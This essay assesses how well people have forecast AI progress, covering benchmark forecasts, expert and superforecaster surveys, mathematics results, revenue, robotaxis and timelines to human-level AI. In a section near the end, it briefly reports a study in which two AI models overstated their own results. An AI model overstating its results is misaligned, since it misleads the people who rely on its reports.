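Nobody who forecasts AI has yet shown good calibration over a large set of questions. Since 2021, most people who forecast AI's test scores have underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who are amateurs with outstanding records on world politics, did so by more than AI specialists. Enthusiasts who expected fast progress came closest, though only over about a year. Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been both too high and too low. Forecast dates for human-level AI now range from the late 2020s to the 2050s and can't be judged yet.

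### Track records outside AI

Dan Luu, the programmer who gave Kurzweil 7% for accuracy, also scored other futurists he found on Wikipedia. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon got 10%. For comparison, Luu added some people he remembered as having been right. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, got about 50% for nine predictions he made in 2004, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets.

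Luu concluded that the better forecasters knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the worse ones applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to everything. This is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because Luu chose the good forecasters for having been right, so we can't tell how many equally well-informed people were wrong. Caplan's perfect record also came in large part from betting mostly against other people's unlikely claims.

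In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky tried to avoid this bias by choosing people who were famous for something other than their predictions. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from the nonfiction of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb searched about a third of that nonfiction. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, and "difficult" predictions are those that went beyond the trends of their time or were unusually detailed.

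| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Hit rate without the ambiguous | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky called the overall record "fine", and Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, wrote that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Both verdicts are a little generous, because the hit rates fall to 35%, 40% and 28% if the ambiguous predictions count as failures. Most of the predictions also had no date, which makes it hard to say whether they came true late, so Arb gave them the writer's average horizon.

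Philip Tetlock has better evidence, because he collected forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. Starting in the 1980s, he gathered tens of thousands of forecasts from nearly 300 experts who commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Those who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one theory, which is consistent with Luu's impression.

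In 2011 Tetlock and his colleagues entered a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the American intelligence services. They recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate 2% superforecasters. The superforecasters stayed accurate in later years, so they were not simply lucky. But most of their questions were settled within about a year, and Tetlock's political experts had been less accurate at longer range. In a later study of judgements from 1988 and 1997, however, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, even over 25 years, but not at predicting which borders would change.

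### Test scores and the 2022 tournament

AI developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid skilled forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. The best AI at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and did not expect 50% until 2025, but a Google model reached 50% in June 2022. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, but overestimated it on a test of whether AI can recognise images altered to fool it.

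The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put similar questions to 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
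| The score AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gives a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95, and 8.6% gives 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored better, at 0.25. The superforecasters were surprised on four questions, which is stronger evidence of poor calibration than a single surprise. If their probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of all four outcomes would have been about 1 in 32,000. The questions were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised every score, but under their forecasts the chance of all four still could not have exceeded 2.3%, the smallest of the four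 probabilities.

The specialists did better on AI, but perhaps only because they expected more progress in everything. They were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slow. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both were no more accurate than a simple extension of the current trend.

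### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, the group that reconstructed Kurzweil's calculation for 2045, has also helped survey people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of them gave even odds that AI would match people at translation by 2024, at writing school essays by 2026, and at writing a bestselling book by 2049. The translation date was about right, and AI could write a competent school essay about three years before the forecast date.

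The same people gave about 2061 as the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave a date more than 70 years later for when every occupation would be automated, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks. Answers that depend so much on the wording can't both be calibrated. The dates also changed quickly between surveys. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations, and those surveyed in autumn 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, gave 2047 and 2116. Few of them probably had a settled date in mind.

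Their shorter-term forecasts were also too slow. In 2023 they gave a 50% chance that AI could build a website that takes payments from scratch by 2028, but coding agents can already do this.

### Almost everybody missed the mathematics

More than 1,000 researchers answered another of these surveys in December 2024. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI to solve one of the most important unsolved problems was about 2054. The survey question used the Millennium Prize Problems as its example. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

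OpenAI solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts, each solving an important open problem (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a proof-checking language, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several programs within a day.

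More recent forecasts were better than the researchers' 2054, but not by enough. In June 2025 the institute behind the 2022 tournament began a monthly survey of 339 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. For 2030, the median was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters. Todd, who is on the panel, had given 7% for the end of 2027 and now calls that "woefully off".

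On Metaculus, the median date for resolving the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s in July and still around 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that many users seldom update their answers, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Within a week of the announcement, traders on a prediction market raised the chance that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be settled before 2028 from 5% to over 50%, which Mowshowitz thought was an overreaction.

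The most accurate public statement came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had a product to promote. He said early in 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and a rival solved one about 20 months later. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helps to run the expert panel, took the remark seriously. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he put the chance of a solution at 40% for 2030, twice the median.

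Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027, and that forecast will probably count as a success. He had read the Clay institute's rules, which require two years to pass after publication before a solution counts, so no problem that AI solved in 2026 can qualify before late 2028. Knowing the rules will improve his Brier score, but his forecast was no guide to when AI would be able to do the mathematics.

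### Who did better over a year

At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year. The 421 who answered were mostly young AI professionals who expected human-level AI soon, half of them by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives their median forecasts:

| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
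| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer-security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These are the best AI forecasts described here, but they were easier to make than they look, because OpenAI had just announced a model that scored 72% on the software test and 24% on FrontierMath. The same people did worse when asked for probabilities. They gave 60%, 30% and 65% to three increases in the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, and all three happened. Their Brier score was (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.1225)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

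The expert panel, which began later in the year, was much more cautious. Its median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. AI had passed 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, by the end of 2025, yet only a quarter of the panel's superforecasters expected 60% or more by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

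Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he guessed that the pace would fall about halfway back to the older trend. He also thought in percentage points, which understates progress at low scores, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A score that keeps doubling from 1% takes five steps to reach 32% and one more to reach 64%. Something like this happened with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that people can solve without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, found that the leading models scored under 1% in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

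One well-known forecast predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Unlike ISTAG, they stated a goal of "predictive accuracy", and they included many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. The clearest miss was on the software test, where the score was 74.5% in mid-2025 and the forecast was 85%.

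They graded their own forecasts, a practice that made Kurzweil's record look better than it was, but they published each number and outcome and gave themselves less than full marks. They should also have expected events to run somewhat behind the story, because it showed the year they thought most likely and their median dates were later. At 75% of the story's pace, a step due after 12 months takes 16, which is a smaller error than most of the cautious forecasters made.

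### Money, work and robotaxis

Scored forecasts only partly support the popular view that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate its effects in the world. Epoch AI quotes a similar view from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thought models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the pessimists did.

These forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low. The AI Digest readers expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year between them by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion by July, as Todd reports. Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning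 about $65 billion.

Use at work also grew slightly faster than expected. Most of the panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and Todd puts the actual figure at 5.7%. But revenue can rise well before customers produce more. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%. Most forecasters expected no large effect on national output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

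Robotaxis are the best example of forecasters expecting too much. The panel's experts expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, up from 0.27% at the end of 2024. Mayland, who gave more weight to factories and city regulators, expected 2.2%. Waymo gave about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024 and more than half a million in November 2026, according to Fortune. If the whole market has not grown, that is a share of about 0.9%. The number of rides would have to more than double to reach Mayland's forecast and rise eightfold to reach the experts' forecast.

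The AI Digest readers also overestimated public alarm. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Forecasters seem to have underestimated products that anyone can start using over the internet, and overestimated changes that need new machines, permits or a shift in public opinion. This pattern is tentative because so few questions have been settled.

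### Does a good record on tests support a date?

There is little evidence that people who predict next year's AI test scores well are also better at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In the AI Digest survey, readers who expected human-level AI by 2030 and those who expected it later were about equally accurate. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

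Two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. Erdil expects human-level AI much later than Lifland does, largely because he considers benchmarks a poorer guide to real work.

The best-known attempt to turn test scores into dates uses measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI agents. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. In spring 2026, experts expected this "time horizon" to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

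To get a date, a forecaster must also decide what time horizon would let a company replace its programmers. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years of work to one because a new model had impressed him, and that he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

If the horizon grows steadily from three hours and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching a one-year horizon takes log₂(2,000/3), or about 9.4 doublings. At four months each, that is just over three years. Reaching a three-year horizon takes 11 doublings, or about five years at 5.5 months each. Together, the two changes move the date by almost two years. METR's future results will test the doubling time, but nobody can test the required horizon until companies replace their programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,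 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that perhaps no horizon would be long enough, and began to rely more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

### The forecasts that are still open

The expert panel last gave dates in April and May 2026, before most of the year's results in mathematics. It forecast whether and when AI would outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost, with most of the panel agreeing that this had happened. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047.

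These dates are easy to misread because they assume it happens this century, and there is a 20% chance that it doesn't. An overall probability of 50% therefore corresponds to a conditional probability of 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The median expert gave a 75% conditional probability that it happens before 2065, so the year with even odds overall is probably in the late 2050s.

Another of the panel's answers is harder to interpret. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave "rapid" progress by 2030 a 23% chance. A critic commenting on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario. An expert who was certain that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" could answer 23% while thinking there was no chance that a majority would choose it.

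Individuals who published forecasts in November 2026 mostly gave earlier dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel abandoned his view that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of the progress in mathematics. In a debate Patel hosted two weeks later, Erdil gave a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and a median of 2040 for full automation. None of these forecasts can be scored yet, and more than one could be right because their definitions differ.

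### Would AI that does AI research break the pattern?

The methods described so far assume that past rates of progress predict future ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption is failing, because AI now does much of the research that improves AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI. AI alone would then speed up progress by a factor of about 2^0.8, or 1.7, so a year's progress at the historical rate would take about seven months. If the resulting models speed up research further, the next year's worth will take even less time. Lifland and colleagues now expect that, at some point in 2027, there will be an AI that a company would prefer to the best human research team.

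AI's success in mathematics supports this somewhat. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that the same methods should make AI good at anything with a definite test, including building better AI.

Sceptics have several replies. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3 AI's share of the speed-up is only about 23%. Research also includes steps that better software can't shorten, such as waiting for chips to finish an experiment. If those steps take half the time, AI can at most double the speed of research. AI also still seems weak at coming up with original ideas about its own design. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results.

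Kurzweil's equations contained a similar loop, but the price of computing didn't follow his curve. He largely assumed his loop, whereas METR has tried to measure this one at a working company. The measurement is rough, but it is a reason to give the early dates more weight than they had a year ago. I would give them less weight than Lifland and colleagues do, because a company that works faster is still some way from not needing its researchers.

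Their forecast will at least be among the first to be settled, since 2027 ends in 13 months. They assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down by much, so the forecast could not be scored if governments ordered a pause or companies agreed to one.
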